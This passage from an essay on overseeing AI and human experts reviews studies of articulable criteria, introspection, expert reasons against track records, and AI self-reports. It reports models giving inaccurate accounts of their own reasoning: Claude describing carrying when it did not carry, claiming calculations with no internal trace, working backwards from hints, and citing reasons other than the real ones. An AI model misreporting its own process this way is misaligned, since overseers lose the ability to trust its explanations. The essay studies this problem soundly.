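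Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o two sets of general tips from college websites on correcting students. The replies scored about as well overall as those written with the eight steps, but 0.4 and 0.6 points lower on usefulness. The general tips were enough to make a reply kind, but the transcripts also helped make it instructive. This is the best evidence that the transcripts contributed something specific to mathematics.

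### Comparing written criteria with a trained model

The steps in the tutoring study don't show how much of the experts' judgement they left out. One way to measure this is to train a second model directly on the judgements and see how much better it predicts them than the written criteria do. This difference is the articulation gap. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured it on 42 prediction tasks in coding, mathematics, law, academic peer review, journalism, fiction and humour.

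They didn't ask anyone for opinions. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of what people had actually chosen, such as which papers a conference accepted, which stories won prizes and which jokes readers voted for. For each task they built three predictors:

1. The first used only computer programs, which might check whether a code change makes failing tests pass.
2. The second added criteria written in plain language, such as whether a mathematical argument leaves any gaps. A language model read each text and scored it on each criterion, and a trained model combined the scores.
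3. The third, the full model, was a language model trained on the texts themselves and people's choices, along with the scores on the criteria.

They measured each predictor by the probability that it ranks a chosen text above one that was not chosen, so guessing scores 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that the written criteria capture is then

share = (criteria's score − 0.5) / (full model's score − 0.5)

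For votes on short stories on Reddit, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria's margin above 0.5 is therefore 0.165/0.292, or 57%, of the full model's. Personal taste that no model could predict isn't counted in the numerator or the denominator.

In coding, mathematics, law and journalism, programs and written criteria together captured at least 85% of the predictable preference. In humour, fiction and peer review they captured 61% to 85%. Single tasks varied more than whole fields, and the share missed ranged from 8% to 28% in coding tasks and from 8% to 26% in mathematics tasks. Criteria such as misdirection accounted for about 85% of the preference in votes on jokes, which was more than Spangher and colleagues expected for humour.

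Programs alone did much worse, capturing 13% to 80%. In mathematics, checks on correctness hardly predicted which answer an online questioner would accept, scoring 0.55 at most. Written criteria such as brevity and clarity scored about 0.65.

The result could be an artefact if the search had simply missed some good criteria. Spangher and colleagues estimate what they missed with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If most of the fish in a new catch already carry tags from earlier catches, few untagged fish are left in the lake. Here language models proposed criteria in rounds. Let μ be the fraction of proposals in the last round that were new, and g the amount by which that round improved the predictions. The estimated limit on what further rounds could add is

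g × μ/(1 − μ)

The estimated gain from all future rounds is gμ + gμ² + gμ³ + …, where g is the last round's gain and μ is the fraction of its proposals that were new. This assumes that each round adds μ times as much as the one before. If the last round added 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, all future rounds would add about 0.001. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated ceiling was 0.668.

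The method assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. To test this, Spangher and colleagues cut their searches short at 30 different points and checked how much the later rounds had added, which never exceeded the limit. They also calculated how valuable one late discovery would have to be to close the gap. But the limit covers only criteria that this kind of search would eventually propose. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might suggest one that no language model would.

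The full model might also score higher because it learned something irrelevant, such as the time of day when a story was posted. Spangher and colleagues looked for such clues and removed their influence, which lowered the full model's score on the Reddit stories but left a gap of 34% to 43%. Better wording raised the criteria's score by at most 0.05, and the researchers estimate that a perfect judge would add at most 0.031. Neither is enough to close the gap in any task, though 0.05 is a large fraction of the gap in some.

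The gap affects which texts a model would pick. In 13 of 16 tasks where people had chosen among several texts, such as answers to one question, the full model was more likely to match their choice than a model using only the written criteria was. The difference was largest for citations of academic papers. When the two models chose different papers, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. Rewarding an AI system using only the written criteria would leave out part of what readers want.

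### Is the gap tacit knowledge?

Spangher and colleagues decline to call the gap tacit knowledge. They reached it by ruling out other explanations, and one they didn't think of could still account for it. They also haven't shown that what the full model has learned resembles what an editor or reviewer has in mind. The gap is a difference between two computer models, and its size depends on how good each one is.

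Some of Spangher and colleagues' evidence fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a society rather than to any one person. Gaps tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. In fiction, written criteria fully accounted for editors' best-of lists but for only 57% of the preference in readers' votes. But that difference may arise because editors apply more uniform standards than thousands of voters with different tastes. The researchers had ratings from individual judges only for peer review, so they couldn't separate a shared but unstated standard from differences in taste.

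Two people also read 50 texts from each task that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did. They noticed clear writing, surprising endings and new ideas. Readers can name these qualities and partly describe them, but struggle to do so precisely enough for someone else to apply the description. A judge who sees only one story also can't tell whether its idea is new, however good the instructions are. The full model had seen thousands of other stories in training. For qualities like novelty, an overseer may need to provide more context instead of better instructions.

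The high shares for coding and law are encouraging for amplification, but they concern only whether people can state the criteria, not whether they can divide the reading. The judge read the whole text for every criterion. A criterion like "every step follows from the last" is easy to write down and to check on one page, but a participant who sees only that page can't tell whether the whole argument holds together.

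## Which deserves more trust, an expert's reasons or an expert's record?

An overseer who can't get an expert to state all their criteria can still ask why the expert made a particular judgement, or look up how often the expert has been right. Psychologists have studied how reliable each kind of evidence is, starting with the reasons people give for ordinary choices.

### Reasons that sound right

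*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, perhaps because shoppers tend to hold off choosing until they have seen everything. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer suggested it.

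In an experiment from 1931, the psychologist N. R. F. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when he pressed them. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which helped nobody, and they all said the twirling had helped them.

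Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by asking what would plausibly cause such a judgement. If so, an outsider who knows only the outline of the case should explain the judgement just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having people read a file about a woman applying to work at a crisis centre. The files varied in five details, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who saw no file, guessed how each detail would affect the ratings.

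| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with the actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers correctly reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows that grades should count, but outsiders also guessed correctly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. They applied this to experts too. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can partly state how much weight they give to each piece of information, but they may only be remembering the rules they learned in training.

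Critics objected that the Bellows study used the wrong statistical test, and a reanalysis found signs that readers had some access to their own reasoning. The stocking study was also a hard test for the shoppers, because each chose only once and the effect of position shows up only in a comparison of many shoppers. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

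More recent work suggests that people describe their decisions more accurately when they have to think about them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, as someone does when renting a home, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers used computer models to infer people's methods from their choices. People's reports were more accurate than those of informed observers, which is the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set. Both sets of results can be right if people know roughly how they weighed the things they considered, but not what else influenced them.

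### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to catch people giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times per person, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

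People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. In a later experiment by the same researchers with jam and tea, people noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found people's reasons equally detailed, emotional and confident with and without a swap. Some reasons could apply only to the wrong face, such as a feature that the chosen woman didn't have. Others could apply only to the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped photograph, so people had not entirely lost their real reasons. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) presents this "choice blindness" as a way to continue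 Nisbett and Wilson's research.

Nothing much depends on which stranger is prettier, and a doctor who has spent an hour on a case would probably notice if someone swapped the diagnosis. But the experiment shows why good reasons can be poor evidence. Suppose an overseer is deciding between answers A and B, and an expert gives reasons for A. By Bayes' rule,

odds on A afterwards = odds on A before × P(reasons | A is right) / P(reasons | B is right)

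If the expert could have given equally good reasons for A when B was right, the last fraction is 1 and the overseer has learned nothing from them. If an expert who favours A gives convincing reasons 90% of the time when A is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, hearing convincing reasons should raise an overseer's confidence in A from 50% to only 60%.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought that researchers were asking people the wrong questions. Their paper *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that people can report what they are paying attention to, or what they still remember having attended to, but have to infer the answer to any other question.

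Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying 17 by 24 says "340" and "68" as the numbers come up, but someone who has to explain each step must also produce reasons that may not have crossed their mind. Ericsson and Simon predicted that thinking aloud would slow people down without changing how they think, but that explaining could change it. They also distrusted general questions asked afterwards, such as "How did you do these tasks?", though they thought people could recall particular thoughts if asked immediately. In Maier's experiment, people who said the solution came in a single step didn't remember the hint they had been given, but everyone who described more than one step remembered it.

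In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested the prediction about performance with a meta-analysis of 94 studies that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud made no difference to people's performance on average, but having to explain their thoughts improved it. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review that summarises the meta-analysis, adds that the effect of thinking aloud may depend on the task.

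This supports half of Ericsson and Simon's case, that thinking aloud doesn't usually disturb performance. But a report can leave the thinking undisturbed and still be incomplete or wrong. Better evidence of accuracy comes from using the reports to predict what people will do. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had language models search for theories of how people choose between gambles. Theories based on both choices and think-aloud records predicted new choices significantly better than theories based on choices alone. *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (2026) found that reasons taken from what people said gave a simpler and more informative account of their decisions than reasons inferred from their choices.

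This method suits choices between gambles, which involve comparing a few stated numbers. It is harder to use with experts. Ericsson and Simon argue that a process that once took conscious steps becomes automatic with practice and leaves only its result in memory. They compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes the program faster but hides the intermediate stages. An expert who thinks aloud may therefore say less than a beginner about the same step.

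Asking experts to explain a judgement can change it. Ericsson and Simon describe a study in which clinical psychologists judged two series of patient profiles, and some had to explain their judgements in the second series. Those who explained took two or three times as long as those who stayed silent. A formula fitted to their judgements in one series was also worse at predicting their judgements in the other, so they had probably changed how they weighed the information. The study doesn't show whether their judgements got better or worse. An overseer who asks for an explanation during the task may therefore get reasons for a different judgement from the one the expert would have made alone.

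### When describing does harm

In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face, while others listed American states and their capitals. In one experiment, the people who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup of eight photographs. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing.

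Later studies found smaller effects, so Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) organised a large replication, *Registered Replication Report*, with methods that the laboratories agreed in advance. By mistake, the instructions put two of the tasks in the wrong order, so people in 31 laboratories described the robber straight after the video and saw the lineup 20 minutes later. Describing him lowered correct identifications by only 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). Researchers in 22 of the laboratories then repeated the experiment in the intended order, with the description 20 minutes after the video and just before the lineup. This time, describing him lowered correct identifications by 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5), with a reduction in every laboratory.

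The effect is therefore real, but its size depends on timing. Describing the robber may have made people more cautious rather than worsened their memory of him. When they made a mistake, they were more likely than those who hadn't described him to say that he wasn't in the lineup. The robber was in every lineup, so the experiment couldn't separate the two explanations.

Ericsson (2002) discusses verbal overshadowing in terms of think-aloud theory, which recommends letting people express their thoughts freely. The witnesses in the overshadowing experiments instead had to describe every feature of a face for five minutes, which few people would do while remembering someone. For judgements that depend on how something looks, an overseer would do better to get the verdict first and ask for the description afterwards.

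### Experts against formulas

The other option is to ignore the reasons and count how often the expert is right. The psychologist Paul Meehl did this in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which reviewed about 20 studies comparing trained people's predictions with those of simple formulas. These formulas were based on what had happened to earlier cases, whereas Goldberg's copied psychologists' own judgements.

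In one study, university counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing each student for 45 minutes. They could also see school grades, several aptitude tests and a long personal statement. A formula that used only school grades and one of the tests was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. Meehl found much the same for other outcomes, such as whether prisoners would break parole. Each counsellor could no doubt have given sensible reasons for a prediction, and an overseer who judged by those reasons would probably have preferred the counsellors to the formula.

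William Grove and colleagues updated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In most of the rest they were about equal. Experience didn't close the gap, and experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview information.

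Meehl knew that a person could sometimes see what a formula missed. A formula might predict that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, as he does every week, but someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. However, people allowed to overrule a formula whenever a case seems special tend to find too many special cases, which makes their predictions less accurate overall.

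Experts may still have skills that a formula lacks, despite these results. Researchers can compare an expert with a formula only after someone has turned each case into numbers, and, as with MYCIN, it may take an expert to notice what to record.

### What fire commanders do

Gary Klein came to the opposite view of experts by studying people who had to act within seconds or minutes. In the 1980s he interviewed experienced fire commanders, expecting to find that they compared two options because they had no time for more. Usually they considered only one. He called his explanation the recognition-primed decision model:

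1. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, which suggests what to aim for, what to watch, what will happen next and what usually works.
2. The commander imagines carrying out the usual action in this particular building.
3. If it seems to work, the commander gives the order. If not, the commander adapts it or goes on to the next most likely action.

When a commander imagines carrying out an action, an overseer has something to check, even if the commander can't say why the action came to mind. The same is true when a chess player calculates the replies to an intuitive move.

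Expectations matter in the model because, when they fail, the commander can tell that the situation is not what it seemed. In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a simple kitchen fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and he felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards, the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, which he hadn't known existed. He thought he had extrasensory perception. The interview revealed that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire. The floor had muffled the noise of the fire below.

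This explanation is plausible, but Nisbett and Wilson would point out that people who don't know the real reason tend to give a plausible one. Another problem is that Klein looked for incidents in which experience had helped, so we can't tell from his cases how often a commander's instinct is wrong.

### When intuition earns trust

Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement and admired Meehl's work, wrote a paper with Klein in 2009. They had expected to disagree but found that they had mostly been studying different professions. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for available signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn those signs.

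A regular environment need not be a certain one. Good poker players often lose a hand, but the odds stay the same and the results come quickly, so players can learn. The conditions give roughly these answers for some familiar judgements:

| Judgement | Do available signs predict the outcome? | Is feedback quick and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| A chess master's move | Yes | Yes |
| A nurse's suspicion of sepsis | Mostly | Yes, usually within a day or so |
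| A radiologist's half-second impression of a breast scan | Weakly | No, a missed cancer may take years to appear |
| A counsellor's forecast of a student's grades | Partly | No, it is slow and may never reach the counsellor |
| A prediction that one company's shares will do better than others | Hardly | Quick, but mostly luck |

The conditions let an overseer roughly judge an expert who has no written record. But they show only that the expert could have learned, not that the expert did. They can also be hard to apply, because an expert may be skilled at one part of a job and not at another.

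Feedback can also mislead, and a record doesn't show skill if the expert's judgement helped to cause the outcome. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a doctor in the early twentieth century who was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting the people whose illness he predicted. An overseer who looked only at his excellent record would have trusted his judgement.

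### Does a reliable judge know?

Chick sexers turned out to be a poor example of people who know without reasons, but philosophers also use an imaginary example. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance, or for or against having it himself. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York. He has no reason to think so, but the belief is true and came from his clairvoyance.

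Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On the simplest version, Norman's belief is justified, and he knows where the President is. BonJour thought this was clearly wrong, because from Norman's own point of view it is an accident that he is right, and he would be just as confident if the belief were a random hunch. BonJour is an internalist about justification, so he thinks a person needs reasons that are available to them.

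Alvin Goldman, the leading reliabilist, replied that Norman should have noticed that he had no good reason to think he was clairvoyant. A belief is not justified if the person has good reason to distrust it, however reliable its source. Goldman later suggested that people judge a belief by comparing its source with a list of sources they already approve of, which includes sight and memory but not clairvoyance. This explains why the case seems odd without requiring everyone to have reasons for trusting their sources. Such a requirement would be too strict, because small children know things from seeing them but can't defend the reliability of eyesight.

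Internalists have a good reply about adults who make judgements for others. If Norman wrote down his hunches for a year and checked them against the newspapers, he would have an excellent reason to trust the next one, and both sides could then agree that he knows. But he could still explain his belief about the President only by pointing to his record.

Even if reliabilists are right that Norman knows without having any reasons, someone else who wants to rely on him needs a reason to think he is reliable. Robert Brandom makes a similar point about chick sexers and other reliable judges: calling someone reliable means being willing to infer from "they believe it" to "it is true", and the observer has to defend that inference. So an overseer needs either grounds for the particular judgement or a track record, whichever theory of knowledge is correct.

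### Where there is no record

A record is weak evidence unless it includes many checked cases. If an expert is wrong a fraction p of the time, the chance of n correct judgements in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An expert who has been right 300 times out of 300 could still be wrong about 1% of the time. A record that long is easy to collect for chick sexers, but not for people who design public transit systems, whose results take years to appear.

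Reasons, unlike a record, don't depend on outcomes. If the steps of an argument are correct and together prove its conclusion, as in a mathematical proof, it doesn't matter whether the expert reached the conclusion by those steps, by instinct or by luck. But the stated reasons for a diagnosis or a design usually only make it more likely to be right, so the overseer has to trust that the expert hasn't left out considerations against it. Whether that trust is justified depends heavily on whether the reasons produced the judgement or the expert found them afterwards.

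So the overseer depends most on a record when the reasons are incomplete, but there is no record for inaccessible information. The model that predicts Alice's words could be right millions of times, but this would support its reports about her thoughts only if it answered both kinds of question in the same way. A model that described her thoughts in whatever way people would find convincing would have the same record as an honest one.

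## Do AI models know things they cannot state?

The worry about Alice assumes that a model can know something other than what it reports. The assumption seems harmless for people, since nearly everyone can recognise a face they can't describe. It needs explaining for a neural network, which is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, none of which can be read as a fact or a rule.

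### One inner state behind many answers

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a definition of tacit knowledge for such systems. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) places it between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program like MYCIN has explicit knowledge because it looks up rules that its programmers wrote down. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule, whatever produces them. A network that always tells cats from dogs may conform to both "pointed ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat", and its answers on ordinary photographs don't show which it uses.

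On Davies's definition, a system tacitly knows a rule if nobody wrote the rule in, but a single inner state causes the whole pattern of outputs that the rule describes. Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". It must meet three conditions:

1. Its inputs and outputs have meanings, so an observer can see that "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" concern the same fact.
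2. One component inside the network leads from all the Eiffel Tower sentences to "Paris", and another from all the Brandenburg Gate sentences to "Berlin".
3. All the sentences about one landmark share some physical feature that engages the right component.

A network that had memorised every sentence separately would give the same answers but fail the second condition. Researchers can tell the two kinds of network apart by altering a component. If one component handles the Eiffel Tower, altering it should change every answer about the tower, whereas in a network that has memorised the sentences, altering a component should change only one answer.

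Davies thought that networks of this kind fail the third condition. The word "coffee" produces slightly different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no fixed feature. Budding replies that the patterns only need to be similar, and language models do represent words with similar meanings by similar patterns. As evidence for the second condition, Budding cites work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a few weights in an early language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then gave directions to the tower that went past the Brandenburg Gate. Such edits usually changed the model's answers to rephrased questions without changing its answers about unrelated facts.

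Peter Hase and colleagues weakened this evidence in 2023 by finding that editing other parts of the network worked about as well as editing the part where Meng's method had located the fact. So even when an edit also changes the answers to rephrased questions, the edited component may not be the one that produced the original answers. Some philosophers also object to calling such a state knowledge, because a system could have it without the concepts needed to state the rule. Budding sets that question aside.

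Even if Budding is right, Davies's definition concerns how a network stores a rule, not whether the network can report it. The edited model could state its new fact about the Eiffel Tower. The rule is tacit only in that an engineer can't read it from the weights without a lot of interpretation. A model is a greater problem for oversight when its answers depend on something it reports wrongly or not at all.

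### Adding without carrying

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model that misreported how it did a sum. Researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two calculations running in parallel, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out its last digit exactly. If the estimate puts the sum in the range from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

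Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic. Its explanation was sensible in general but wrong in this case, like those of people who explain a choice by naming a plausible cause.

The hidden method is easy to describe and to split, since two people working separately could each do one of the calculations. An overseer who only wants to know whether 95 is correct doesn't need the model to report this method, because the schoolbook method proves the answer. The missing report would matter to someone trying to predict the model's mistakes, because they would look for forgotten carries, and the model never carries.

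A model's written reasoning can also be inaccurate. When the same researchers asked for the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched steps they found inside it. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. Finding no trace of a calculation is weaker evidence than the addition example, because the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts.

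### Grandmaster chess without search

Some networks don't produce explanations at all. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the winning chances after every legal move in positions from ten million online games. At a twentieth of a second per move, the roughly 15 billion estimates would take one copy of the engine 24 years. The researchers then trained a network to predict these estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move and chooses the highest-rated one. It doesn't run through the possible replies, although its layers might do something similar internally.

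The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It also found the complete solution to 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memory can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Another network, examined in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), also plays at grandmaster level without search, and won all five of its games against a human player rated over 2100. Networks seem to acquire this kind of skill more easily than skill in words. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning about chess in language.

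Search still helps. Against other programs, the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained had a rating of 2299, while the engine used to train it had a rating of 2713 with a twentieth of a second per move. By the usual rating formula, the network would score about 8% of the points against the engine.

This network's training resembles what amplification aims for. A slow process that examines many lines of play produced the answers, and the network learned to give similar answers in one go. So a verdict given without reasons can come from a step-by-step process, and anyone who doubts the network's move can run the engine and look at the lines. But Stockfish uses a small neural network to judge the position at the end of each line, so the steps reduce unexplained judgement without removing it, much as they do for a human master.

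### Reading a patient's sex from the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They didn't know that the photographs also show whether a patient is male or female. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported that a network trained on nearly 1.8 million images could tell the difference. Given photographs of a random man and a random woman, it would rate the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time.

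Two years later Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. Others soon did, with lower scores. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reported a score of 0.93, and their model correctly classified 78.6% of photographs from an outside source. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reported 0.80 on photographs from a more mixed group of patients. Models can predict sex from these photographs, but how well they do so depends on the patients and the images.

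In 2023 Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what such a network detects, and to teach it to people:

1. They trained a small network on about 3,300 images. It scored 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of new photographs.
2. They studied maps of the regions that most affected its output, and images altered to look more male or more female to the network. From these they wrote down 14 possible differences.
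3. They measured all 14 in 100 photographs that the network had never seen. Nine differed between the sexes.
4. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs, and five held up. Men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and more junctions, vessels that covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and a darker ring around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

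They then showed 26 eye doctors pairs of photographs and asked which was the man's. The doctors were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, which included a description of the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, they were right 65.9% of the time. A group of 31 people with no experience of such images improved about as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%. As with the chick-sexing sheet, knowing where to look mattered more than years of practice.

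Because the doctors chose between two photographs, their results are roughly comparable with the networks' scores. The doctors scored about 16 points above chance and Poplin's network scored 47 points above, so the doctors had acquired perhaps a third of that network's ability. They had acquired at least 70% of the small network's ability. These figures are rough because the photographs differed.

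Delavari and colleagues think people may have adopted everything the researchers had extracted from the small network. Equal accuracy doesn't show this, because people and the network could be using different cues. The five differences are also slight. The largest, in the number of junctions, is 0.30 standard deviations, which by itself would identify the man's retina in only about 58% of pairs. So the doctors may have learned something from the feedback that nobody had described to them, as novices do with breast scans.

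Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, describe a formula that predicts a person's sex from 42 measurements that eye doctors already understood, including the colour around the optic disc and the angles of the main vessels. It was correct for 80.4% of people aged 40 or over. They contrast this with 97% for AI and say that the features the networks use remain elusive.

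The gap is smaller than that comparison suggests, because the 0.97 refers to pairs of photographs. If the network's outputs follow bell curves of equal width, it would be right about 91% of the time on single photographs. The formula was also right slightly more often than Korot's model (80.4% against 78.6%), although that model was tested on photographs from an outside source, which is harder. Much of what the networks detect may therefore be measurable in terms that doctors know. But no doctor could weigh 42 measurements by eye, and nobody has shown that the networks use the same ones.

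### Models that can report what they learned

Language models can sometimes put into words a pattern that no training example stated. In 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one. The models could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer other questions about it. The results were less reliable with smaller models and more complicated patterns.

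In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues extended this from facts to habits. For example, they trained models to make risky choices without describing the choices as risky, and the models then described themselves as bold or reckless. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to a model's weights is enough to produce this effect, as is adding a single fixed pattern to the model's inner activity.

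These results show that a model can sometimes state what it has learned. But the models already had the words "Paris" and "reckless". If training merely strengthens a trait that a model already represents, the model already has a word for it. Nobody had a name for the difference between men's and women's retinas, and the experiments don't show that a model could report a pattern that people have no words for yet.

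*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models whose decisions came to follow a learned rule long before the models could accurately report it. The ability to report it then appeared quite suddenly. In between, the models had tacit knowledge in the everyday sense, since they used a rule they couldn't state. Longer training might fix this in some cases, but an overseer couldn't tell from the decisions alone whether a model had become able to report its rule.

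A correct report might also come from general knowledge about AI models rather than from the model's knowledge of itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people, by comparing self-reports with outsiders' guesses. They used nine sets of tests, one of which measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They recorded each model's behaviour in many situations, asked it to predict its own rates of behaviour, and averaged the correlation between predictions and behaviour across models and tests.

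| What the researchers asked | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |

Models were no better at predicting their own behaviour than at predicting that of AI agents in general, and this was also true of newer, larger models such as GPT-5.5. Similarity between models doesn't explain the result, because in some of the tests most of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so self-knowledge could have improved the predictions.

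Models describe their own behaviour better when developers train them to do it. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a different model trained on the same behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behaviour, but the training changed the behaviour, so the models partly described what they used to do. *Introspective Coupling* (2026), by contrast, reports that as training changed the models' behaviour, their explanations followed the new behaviour, even though the explanations they were learning to imitate stayed the same. Such training might therefore work for some kinds of report but not others.

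Researchers have also trained models to report much smaller details, such as how active one artificial neuron is when the model reads a particular word. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses the problem that a model could give the right number without drawing on the neuron at all. One test for this is to change the model's inner state and see whether its report changes too. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applied such a test while keeping the text the same, and found that the models' reports responded to the changes.

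Researchers dispute whether any of this counts as introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that models explain their own inner states better than other models do only because they already work with those states, while another model has to learn to translate them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. For oversight, a true report is useful however the model arrives at it, but a true report of one neuron's activity does not amount to a reason that a person could check.

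### Where models differ from human experts

AI models resemble human experts most in how they behave. Both can be right without giving their reasons, and both can give a plausible explanation that doesn't describe what they did. They differ mostly in what an overseer can do about this, and some of the differences make the problem easier.

**Researchers can look inside a model and change it.** Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is. When they replaced the model's inner representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Nobody can similarly alter one pattern in a chess master's memory and see which move comes to mind. This is Davies's kind of evidence, and it doesn't rely on the model's own account. However, understanding what the method finds takes a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

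**Researchers can copy a model and run it again.** Each shopper in the stocking study chose only once, but a model can answer the same question a thousand times with one detail changed and no memory of earlier attempts. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models examples in which the first option was always correct. The models then tended to choose the first option, but usually gave other reasons for their choice. Reruns can reveal what affects an answer, but not whether the answer is true when nobody can check it.

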